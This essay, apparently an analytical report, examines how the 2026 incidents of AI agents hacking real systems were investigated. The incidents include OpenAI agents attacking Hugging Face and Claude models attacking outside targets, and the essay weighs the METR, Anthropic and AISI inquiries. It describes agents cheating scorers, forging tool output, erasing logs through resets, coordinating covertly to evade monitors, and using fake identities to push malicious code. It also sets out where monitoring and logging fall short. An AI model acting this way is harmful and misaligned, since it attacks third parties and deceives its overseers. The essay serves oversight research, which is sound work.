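In its summary of 26 August, OpenAI gives its own explanation, naming four patterns that contributed: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency of agents to adopt goals from one another. It believes the unauthorised communication began when training in which agents were supposed to work together affected how they behaved when they were supposed to work alone. OpenAI also states in its technical report that HPIM's training overlapped with the period when the earlier message board and the unintended internet access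 existed. HPIM may therefore have learned during training that it could find other agents, which would help explain how quickly its agents built a new board in July.

These claims deserve some credit, because a company has little reason to invent evidence that its own training encouraged break-ins. But they are not a tested explanation. Forbidden probing became more frequent during one training run that contributed to HPIM, and other things also changed during that run, including the model's general ability. Researchers could separate the effects of these changes with the ablation tests that METR's proposal included as an ideal, but these are expensive, and three people could not have done them in six days.

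The question that OpenAI added skews the findings further. The investigators could examine ExploitGym, which outside cybersecurity researchers had built, but not OpenAI's training. So the investigators most closely checked the part of the explanation that blames somebody else's benchmark. OpenAI may not have intended this, and the question was a good one because impossible tasks clearly mattered. But anyone who trusts only the outside findings will probably give the benchmark too much weight.

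### How common the behaviour is

METR's figures support only a narrow estimate of frequency. About 1,200 agents used the message board, which is at most 6% if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 in all. But many of the others had tasks they could solve, or budgets too small for much to go wrong, so the share among agents with the same opportunity must be higher.

The investigators selected transcripts by searching for the message board's address. This was the right way to study the board, but they learned almost nothing about agents that never found it. Some of those agents may have given up honestly, and others may have attacked something on their own.

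Evidence from outside the scope makes it very likely that the attack was part of a pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR's survey of four large developers, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

The clearest case came to light less than two weeks after METR's report. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, an independent group of researchers, found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits in roughly two months to DseWiki, a nearly abandoned site about programming that anyone can edit. The agents used it to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the site's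 moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page.

OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and has not said when it found out. Nightingale noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the wiki, and inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It called the episode misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and said that the industry has no standard for what to disclose.

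If the episode was similar to the others, it is one more reason to see the Hugging Face attack as part of a pattern. How often such episodes happen is still unknown. To estimate this, investigators would need to search a random sample of OpenAI's training and test runs, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

### Whether OpenAI has fixed the problem

OpenAI left both safeguards and planned repairs out of scope, so METR's report cannot support any conclusion about either. The events of early July are a reason for caution. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed a shared password from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests that agents could send to it. These changes closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had built a new message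 board by writing messages into folder names and had found another way onto the internet.

The measures OpenAI announced in August go much further than the scope it set for the investigation. The company promises stronger isolation of test environments, tighter limits on internet access, stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, and much more computing power for monitoring chains of thought. Isolation could contain agents whatever their motives, as long as they can't find flaws in it. The alignment requirements are meant to change those motives, and an outsider would need access to training to judge whether they do.

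Monitoring depends on agents' reasoning continuing to reveal what they are doing. In HPIM, it mostly did. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra found a substantial decline in how much its chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehaviour. A monitor that would have caught HPIM may therefore miss the same behaviour in a newer model. An investigation that covered the remedies could have tested this by giving a recent model ExploitGym's impossible tasks with the new controls in place and checking how soon the monitor raised an alarm.

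### Criticism of the scope, and the replies

Critics objected soon after the reports appeared. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the news of a Senate inquiry into OpenAI, described the outside investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that dozens of properly independent people should be working with as much time and access as they need.

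Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. In Nolan's account, he compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. If anything, the comparison understates the reading, since many of the transcripts would each fill thousands of pages. It is less exact about the wreckage, which crash investigators cannot get back. OpenAI says that it deactivated and encrypted HPIM, so the model still exists and OpenAI could let investigators run it under secure conditions. There are good reasons to restrict access to a model that has just broken into another company, but OpenAI can reverse that decision whenever it likes.

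OpenAI's own report does not make up for the narrow scope of METR's, because it contains little evidence that a reader could check. Forlini points out that it omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, and all of the agents' messages that staff had shown at the Black Hat conference. Hugging Face's post-mortem is slightly shorter but includes specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI did quote some of the agents' messages and reasoning in the summary it published the same day. But readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's word about training, the May events and the compromise of its own network.

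The critics' best argument is the German wiki episode. If the agreement had included METR's question about a wider pattern, the investigators would have asked OpenAI in July or August what similar cases it knew of. If the unnamed employees are right that OpenAI knew about the wiki by then, the company would have had to reveal the episode or mislead the investigators it had chosen. Under the actual agreement, OpenAI could answer every question honestly without mentioning the wiki.

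In OpenAI's defence, METR published the limits of its investigation. On the first page of its text, METR lists the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs as excluded. It gives the other exclusions, including the wider pattern and the origin of the behaviour in training, in a later section on scope. Nobody who reads that far should mistake the report for a full inquiry. OpenAI was less careful in its summary, which describes METR's work as an investigation of "model alignment issues involved in this incident". Someone who reads only that would naturally assume the work covered training.

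OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice, first to clarify questions and run more experiments and then to study a much fuller set of transcripts, although the original two-day plan did not require it to. This greatly improved the answers, but the questions and dates stayed the same, so the extra data did not help with topics that were out of scope. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail, and METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. A developer that receives only criticism for opening its records may keep them closed next time, and the public would then know less than it does now.

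A narrow investigation can also be a good one. METR had said in July that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner than a full one. Cotra's account shows how much there was to establish. She began by thinking that a few agents had escaped separately, that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled, and that the agents were after the answer keys, and she was wrong on every point. The investigators did not discover that the agents had tried to tamper with their own transcripts until the second-to-last day. If the same three people had tried to answer more questions in the same six days, they would probably have answered all of them less well.

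This is a convincing defence of leaving out training, which was the most time-consuming topic and the one that touches most on trade secrets, and a fair defence of leaving out OpenAI's remedies, many of which did not exist yet. It is a weaker defence of leaving out the week after 13 July, because OpenAI had those records and its own staff were already studying them. It hardly justifies leaving out the question about a wider pattern. A full answer would have taken months, but OpenAI could have started one in an afternoon by listing the similar incidents it already knew about. Casar and another Democratic congressman, Pat Ryan, wrote to OpenAI after the attack to ask whether it knew of any. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer.

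## How far can the investigators trust the records they are given?

A wider scope would have let METR's investigators ask more questions, but they would still have had to rely on records that OpenAI selected and agents had partly altered. The records were also far too long for people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading. The evidence that the records were complete is strong, but the evidence for findings that depend on an AI model's interpretation of them is much weaker.

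### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for what it called "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". According to METR, these included Hugging Face's web addresses and internal systems, the flaws the agents exploited, the rented machine they used as a base, and the address of the message board. A search like this favours agents that carried out the break-in, because their commands contain these terms. It tends to miss agents that planned, recruited or worked on other ways of fooling the scorer, even though the attack grew out of that work. It can also miss techniques that OpenAI hadn't yet discovered.

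The search also missed most of the attack, and the first estimate of how much it missed was unreliable. The investigators had found who wrote only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI later matched six of the 15 by searching the same transcripts more thoroughly. It is unclear why OpenAI's selection did so badly, given that the board's address was one of the indicators.

Some published findings still rest on this early set because the investigators did not have time to repeat all their work on the fuller one. For example, the finding that no agent thought hacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts. If none of 30 transcripts showed this belief, the true share of agents who held it could still be as high as nearly 10%. If the sample was only 10, the share could be as high as about 26% (both at 95% confidence, by simple arithmetic). Many agents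 clearly knew they were out of bounds, but a sizeable minority may have believed otherwise.

For the third visit, OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts by searching for the board's address followed by "zz". Agents began their messages with these letters because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. A plain text match involves much less judgement than a list of suspicious signs, and outsiders can work out what it misses. This search over-represents agents that communicated and omits any that attacked Hugging Face without touching the main board.

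The investigators also checked whether "zz" was too narrow. With an OpenAI researcher, they examined the other 18.8 million entries in the same part of Artifactory and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. From a random sample, they estimate that over 90% of those entries came from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks.

The August set contains only ExploitGym runs of HPIM and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it cannot show by itself that no other models or tests were involved. The message board provides better evidence. If other models had posted much there, the investigators would have found many messages that did not come from any run in the set.

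### How complete the records were

In the final matching test, an AI agent searched every transcript for the action that had written each of 100 random messages, and tried other methods if that search failed. It found the exact action for 93 messages, only a likely author for six, and no author for one.

The six messages show how gaps arise in transcripts. Agents posted three of them after their transcripts stop, one half an hour later and another about three and a half hours later. Two came from a single agent whose container, the sealed software environment it worked in, had been reset. The reset wiped both the record and the agent's memory, and the agent remarked in its reasoning on messages it did not remember sending. The breakdown in METR's appendix adds up to 101 messages instead of 100, apparently because of a double count, but either way only one message has no known author.

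METR concludes from this that agents in the set produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. With 99 authors found out of 100, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 94.6% to almost 100%. If the true share were below 94.6%, a sample would give 99 or more less than one time in forty. METR's phrase is therefore fair as a best estimate, though the sample doesn't rule out a figure just under 95%. A stricter reader might accept only the 93 exact matches and the two messages lost in the reset, which gives 95 out of 100 and an interval from about 89% to 98%.

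METR's lower figure for coverage of activity, a bit over 90%, is based on the 93 exact matches, and the interval around them is about 86% to 97%. In a separate estimate of losses from resets, METR first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of agents' running time after they found the board, then lowered this to 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the correction, so readers can't check it.

These are percentages of messages, so agents that posted more have more weight. An agent that posted once would barely affect the test, and one that only read the board would not affect it at all. The text match probably still caught most of the agents that only read the board, because its address would appear in their transcripts when they opened it.

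The gaps matter more than their size suggests because they are not random. Many are at the end of a run, when an agent submits its answer, and METR did not establish which cheating methods agents finally used. Others come from resets, which some agents tried to trigger to erase the record of how they had obtained a flag. An agent that succeeded would also have erased the evidence of its success, but METR is fairly confident that no agent succeeded, since the board records a long series of failed attempts.

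The copy of the board was also incomplete. OpenAI estimates that the copy holds at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. METR's understanding is consistent with that estimate, but METR did not investigate the figure carefully. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets, but METR's searches suggest that this was a small share of the total.

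The matching test protects well against careless omissions but less well against deliberate ones. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise. If OpenAI had withheld only transcripts, the investigators would have found messages without authors. If it had also removed the matching messages, the test would have missed it, because both sets of records came from OpenAI. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and a large deception would have risked contradicting Hugging Face's own logs, but those logs cover only what reached Hugging Face, and most of the agents' work took place inside OpenAI.

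### Records that agents altered

Agents are known to have falsified the recorded output of their tools in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". In his short account of the findings, Greenblatt calls tests like this one "easy-to-notice".

There are probably more altered records than the investigators found. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for them, and later found several it had missed. One was in the transcript of PHASEONE10841, the agent that founded the message board. METR thinks the model had trouble following the more complicated alterations, and that missing stretches of transcript may hide others.

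No search can rule out a perfect forgery, because it would look like an ordinary record. METR argues that large-scale forgery is unlikely because there is a wide gap between a crude test and an alteration that leaves no trace, and some cases in between should have turned up. The investigators' observations of how the technique developed support this argument. At least 30 agents had altered their records by the end of 9 July, and others improved the technique over the next two days in steps visible in the transcripts and on the board. METR also saw no agent announce a more ambitious success on the board, although it did not look thoroughly.

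The technique had limits that help investigators. An agent had to prepare for it with actions that its transcript recorded, and could not use it to see output that the transcript didn't show. An investigator who finds the preparations therefore knows which later entries to distrust. Undetected alterations could mislead investigators about what one agent did at a particular moment, but could hardly have fabricated the message board or the attack, which left traces in hundreds of transcripts and in another company's systems.

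The board is a little less reliable as evidence. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from the week before the copy. METR considers significant changes unlikely, partly because agents had little reason to make them. Anyone who recovers messages from the older installation that OpenAI preserved will also have to consider whether agents changed them, because OpenAI reports that agents could run their own commands on it from 26 June to 4 July.

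### AI agents as analysts

Three people would need nearly eleven years of full-time work each to read all 1,300 transcripts between them, by a rough calculation that METR doesn't make itself. It assumes that each transcript has a million tokens, which is far too low for many of them, and that a token is three-quarters of a word. Someone reading 250 words a minute would then need about 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them. Three people reading twelve hours a day for six days have 216 hours between them, enough for about four transcripts.

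At the final limit of 400 million tokens a minute, GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle process the same amount of text in just over three minutes. The investigators had it search all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read and use the results of some searches.

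The analysis agents made many mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten cases, four to seven of which were wrong. Results also changed with the instructions. Some earlier estimates of the share of agents interested in altering their transcripts were around 50% because they used looser criteria, while METR published 20% as a minimum.

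This unreliability affects some findings much more than others. The count of about 1,200 agents on the board is close to what a plain text search gives, but the count of about 700 attackers depends on what GPT-5.6 Sol classified as taking part. The breakdown of motives relies on the model even more heavily, because it had to infer each agent's motives as well as classify its actions.

METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested the first summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

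An analyst with this bias will tend to overlook deception and see good intentions. METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore one of the least reliable in the report. The finding that no agent alerted a human is more reliable, because such an analyst would probably have reported any attempt. METR suspects that the model may also have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were, so there is reason to be cautious about the more dramatic stories of cooperation.

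GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed a lie. METR's investigators worried that reading about colluding agents might make the model more inclined to collude with them. Deliberate deception seems less likely than ordinary error, because the analysis agents had no obvious reward for protecting the attackers and reported a great deal of incriminating behaviour. But the risk of deception would grow with more capable models, and an investigation that depends on the suspect's cooperation could fail in the most important cases.

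### Chain of thought as evidence

Much of what METR reports about motives comes from the agents' chains of thought, which there are good reasons to take seriously. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), on its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that these models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Because of their architecture, none of them could carry out a long series of dependent reasoning steps without writing them down. A complicated plan should therefore leave traces in the text, although a simple motive need not. METR completed the study before the attack, so applying its findings to HPIM means assuming that HPIM works in the same way.

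The agents in the attack were also candid in their reasoning. They went to great lengths to falsify their actions, but a search found none planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer. One agent seemed to assume that nobody would look, reasoning that its thoughts "aren't necessarily logged". METR doesn't know why agents believed this, but suggests that their candor may come from training, since OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what models write in their chains of thought. If so, investigators can rely on this evidence only as long as models don't learn to tailor their reasoning to readers. OpenAI's own tests of Astra already found its reasoning less revealing.

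Even sincere reasoning shows only what an agent believed. The agents were sure that a strict scorer would read their transcripts, and they were wrong. Reasoning also doesn't show whether an agent did what it intended. One agent, KAM1196A, considered whether to sacrifice its own task for the others and concluded, "We'll honor." The analysis agent that found this passage did not make clear whether KAM1196A did so. The investigators added the story to their report only after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check.

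The records are also hard to interpret because the agents wrote in a shorthand that assumed a lot of context. METR marks several passages whose meaning it could not determine, and an AI analyst could easily invent a meaning for them.

Evidence from outside OpenAI offers a partial check. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and acting with some caution. He had a record of its actions but not of its reasoning. His account fits a transcript in which an agent held a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, though it went on using stolen credentials. The agreement is encouraging, but Carreira's account is not completely independent, because OpenAI had already published its own view of the models' motives when he spoke.

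### Remedies and their costs

Some of these weaknesses are fairly easy to fix before an incident. A developer can send a copy of every action to a separate machine that agents can't reach and that accepts additions but not changes. Such a log would survive resets and prevent later editing. It would not prevent the falsification that METR found, because the output would already be false when it reached the log. To catch that, the developer also needs a record, for example of network traffic, made outside any system the agent can control. These measures require storage for tens of thousands of very long runs, engineering time, and protection for a store of highly sensitive material.

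With better logs, the investigators would also not have had to estimate when each action took place. OpenAI told them that it could not reconstruct the exact times with the time and computing power available. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the investigators' estimates had a typical error of 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Recording the times as the agents ran would have required few resources.

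Direct access to OpenAI's data would have let the investigators draw their own random samples, including from runs in which nothing seemed wrong. Developers have reason to hesitate to give such access, because the same systems hold their most valuable secrets. To expose fewer of those secrets, investigators could write the search and watch an employee run it. OpenAI came close to this in August, when it used a search similar to one METR had proposed. Investigators also need to keep their access until they publish. METR lost track of which agent had written one of the passages it quotes, and could not go back to find out.

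Using several developers' models as analysts would reduce the dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI would have to send confidential transcripts to competitors, whose models might refuse to read them, as Anthropic's did when Hugging Face needed help. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers would keep the transcripts in-house, but would probably be less capable. Agreement between models would be only moderately reassuring, since they may share a tendency to interpret transcripts charitably. Investigators could measure this tendency by planting passages known to contain deception among the transcripts and counting how many each model reports. People would have to write realistic passages, which takes time.

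More time would let the investigators check the AI's work properly, though they still couldn't read everything. If they picked 200 of its judgements at random and spent half an hour on each, they could estimate its error rate to within seven percentage points at worst. This would take 100 hours, or about 33 per person, and delay the work by about a week. They might have avoided even that delay by doing the checks while the draft went back and forth between METR and OpenAI from 19 to 24 August, if they had still had the transcripts.

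## How were the other incidents of 2026 investigated?

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. None of the three organisations had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

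All three incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a flag. The testing company Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

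In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company of the same name online and attacked that company instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry most Python programmers use to install software. Early in the run, it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials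 from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up. It judged that the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that everything they could reach was simulated. It expressed "cautious optimism" because the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warned against reading much into three isolated cases.

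Anthropic had withdrawn this explanation by 9 September, when it published a much longer assessment. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. In the meantime, it had run experiments in which it restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, a method called resampling, and edited the evidence they saw to test whether they would act differently.

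Mythos 5 does not seem to have attacked only because it thought its surroundings were fake. Signs that they were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of output from the incident without the earlier context, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also found the models reckless, in that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

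The research model had stopped its attack, which was encouraging, but when Anthropic reran the model, it continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped by chance. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as real but treated the attack as permitted. It did better in one respect, becoming much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

These findings are more credible than the July ones because they come from experiments and reflect badly on the company that ran them. They also show how much METR lost by being unable to run HPIM at OpenAI. Whether or not the model stops, a transcript records only one outcome, and someone has to rerun the model to learn how typical that outcome was.

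Anthropic also looked at training but found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on, whereas the forbidden probing at OpenAI did. No outsider has published a check of either company's claim.

Anthropic's evidence that newer models are safer is mixed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show whether they would behave better on the real internet.

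### A fourth incident

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that its July search had missed a set of runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. METR's involvement therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had published anything about the others. Anthropic considers the January incident no more severe than the others but has studied it much less.

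It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

That is a far wider search than any other developer has described, but it relies on an AI model's judgement. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads models' chains of thought, and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A reviewing model could dismiss other cases for the same reason. The search did find the PyPI attack, but an outside investigator should still read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

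### The agreement with METR

Anthropic said in July that it was talking to METR about a review, and announced a signed agreement on 9 September, 41 days after it disclosed the incidents, compared with eight days for OpenAI. The terms are much more generous than OpenAI's, judging by the summary at the start of Anthropic's assessment.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks at first; both sides can agree to extend |
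| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI requested | Not listed in the summary |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, selected by OpenAI | "Wide-ranging access" |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol but not HPIM | Access to the relevant models was under discussion in July |
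| Redaction | OpenAI could remove most non-public information | Not covered in the summary |

The extra time may matter most. At OpenAI, METR's investigators learned only on their second visit how much they were missing. In eight weeks they could discover such a gap, ask for more records and repeat their analysis.

Access to transcripts from outside the incident period lets METR ask whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, a question missing from the agreement with OpenAI. The rule about employees is also useful because people who fear breaking a confidentiality agreement tend to say little, but it doesn't oblige anyone to talk. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but any extension needs Anthropic's consent.

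Eight weeks from the announcement ended on 4 November. As of 23 November 2026, METR does not appear to have published a report on the Anthropic incidents. None is on its list of publications, but that list is incomplete, since it also omits the August report on Hugging Face. The list includes two other METR reviews of Anthropic's work from the same autumn. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes the second, which METR published on 5 November after eleven weeks' work, and notes that it is separate from the inquiry into the hacking. METR is small, so it may simply have too few staff for the work.

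METR has not yet reported, so nobody can say where it disagrees with Anthropic. Most of what the public knows about these four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them and which has already had to correct its first account.

### When the evaluator is involved

The error that exposed real companies to Claude arose between Anthropic and Irregular. They reviewed the incidents together, and Irregular also began its own investigation. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible attitude among engineers who want colleagues to admit mistakes, but it leaves the public unable to tell which company left the connection open or whether either should have noticed.

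Irregular also built the environments in the cases involving Meta's and Google's models. A supplier to several developers can repeat the same mistake at all of them, and the pattern would then be easier to see in its records than in any single developer's. But the access that Anthropic describes for METR covers only Anthropic's transcripts and employees. If the explanation is in Irregular's design documents or staff messages, METR will need Irregular's cooperation to find it.

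The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was more directly involved in one incident because it was running the test. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It made the incident public on 4 August, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the disclosure that day.

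UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of these runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

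Five weeks after AISI published this, Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that it had found no evidence of coordination between agents or of attempts to evade oversight. The statement covered only Anthropic's own four incidents, and Anthropic said it had left the AISI case for later. But readers who wanted to know whether Mythos 5 does such things would have got the wrong impression.

AISI openly acknowledged that it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, which it says was common practice, and that it had no system for monitoring the runs live. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to break the rules to solve the task. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, but the faulty prompt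 can't be the full explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

### Two analyses of the same attack

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* calls them a joint review, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that Anthropic did its analysis independently. AISI had an incentive to attribute the behaviour to the model rather than to its own test design, and Anthropic had the opposite incentive.

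Both investigations found serious fault with the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

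Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) used resampling again. According to Kumari, when Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a particular point in the transcript, it began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 83% to 13% when, before the attack began, Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn that real people could be harmed.

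Warnings had much less effect once the attack was under way. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 then stopped on its own in only 2% of runs, and in 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model treated its approach as sound because of its own progress notes, and it discounted later signs of harm.

This makes one of Anthropic's September findings look less reassuring. In the PyPI case, unambiguous evidence was enough to make Mythos 5 stop. The incidents and the edits were different, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a developer shouldn't count on stopping such a model by telling it the truth halfway through.

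The AISI report is also the best outside support so far for Anthropic's account of biased reasoning. The two teams studied the same incident, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be. But Anthropic had already described the same biased reasoning in the PyPI attack, which took place in a different test. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

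XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two analyses differ on why newer models behaved better in the experiments. The rival explanations are better training and awareness of being tested. Anthropic sells the newer models, so an outside opinion would be most useful on this question.

### Who can investigate an evaluator?

AISI chose the scope of its own inquiry. Järviniemi and colleagues focused on the most severe behaviour by Mythos 5 and left aside GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. They considered only the models' alignment. AISI has written separately about its security, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. AISI was assessing its own conduct there, and an outsider might ask who approved the test and whether anyone had objected.

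AISI said in August that it intended METR to carry out an independent review and that they were still working out its scope. METR knows the subject as well as anyone, but it is an awkward choice because AISI is one of its donors. METR also tests hacking-capable models, so it could end up in the same position. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that it had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a fuller update.

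An evaluator can ask another evaluator to investigate, but there are few of them and they share donors, staff and clients. The model's developer understands it best but has an interest in blaming the test. The October analyses suggest a partial solution in which the evaluator and the developer both examine the transcripts and publish separately. Each can then correct the other, though this works less well where their interests coincide. For instance, neither Anthropic nor AISI would gain from a finding that nobody should run such tests with internet access.

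### The incidents compared

The table covers the best-documented incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in 2026.

| Incident | Who detected it | Who investigated | Who set the scope | From detection to disclosure | Report by an outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Both companies; METR with Redwood | OpenAI set METR's dates; they agreed on the questions | Two days from OpenAI's alert | Yes, on 26 August |
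| OpenAI agents break into OpenAI's own network | OpenAI | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike checking key findings | OpenAI | 38 days at most | METR's scope excluded it |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Nightingale; OpenAI at an unknown date | Nightingale, uninvited | Nightingale | Unknown; OpenAI confirmed it after Reuters reported it | Only from public traces |
| Three Claude models break into outside systems | Anthropic | Anthropic with Irregular; METR under agreement | Anthropic for its own review | Six days | None found by 23 November |
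| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic | Anthropic; METR under agreement | Anthropic for its own review | Under six weeks, but about eight months after the event | None found by 23 November |
| Agents target real people in AISI's test | AISI | AISI and Anthropic separately; METR review planned | Each for its own analysis | Seven days | None from a body with no part in the incident |

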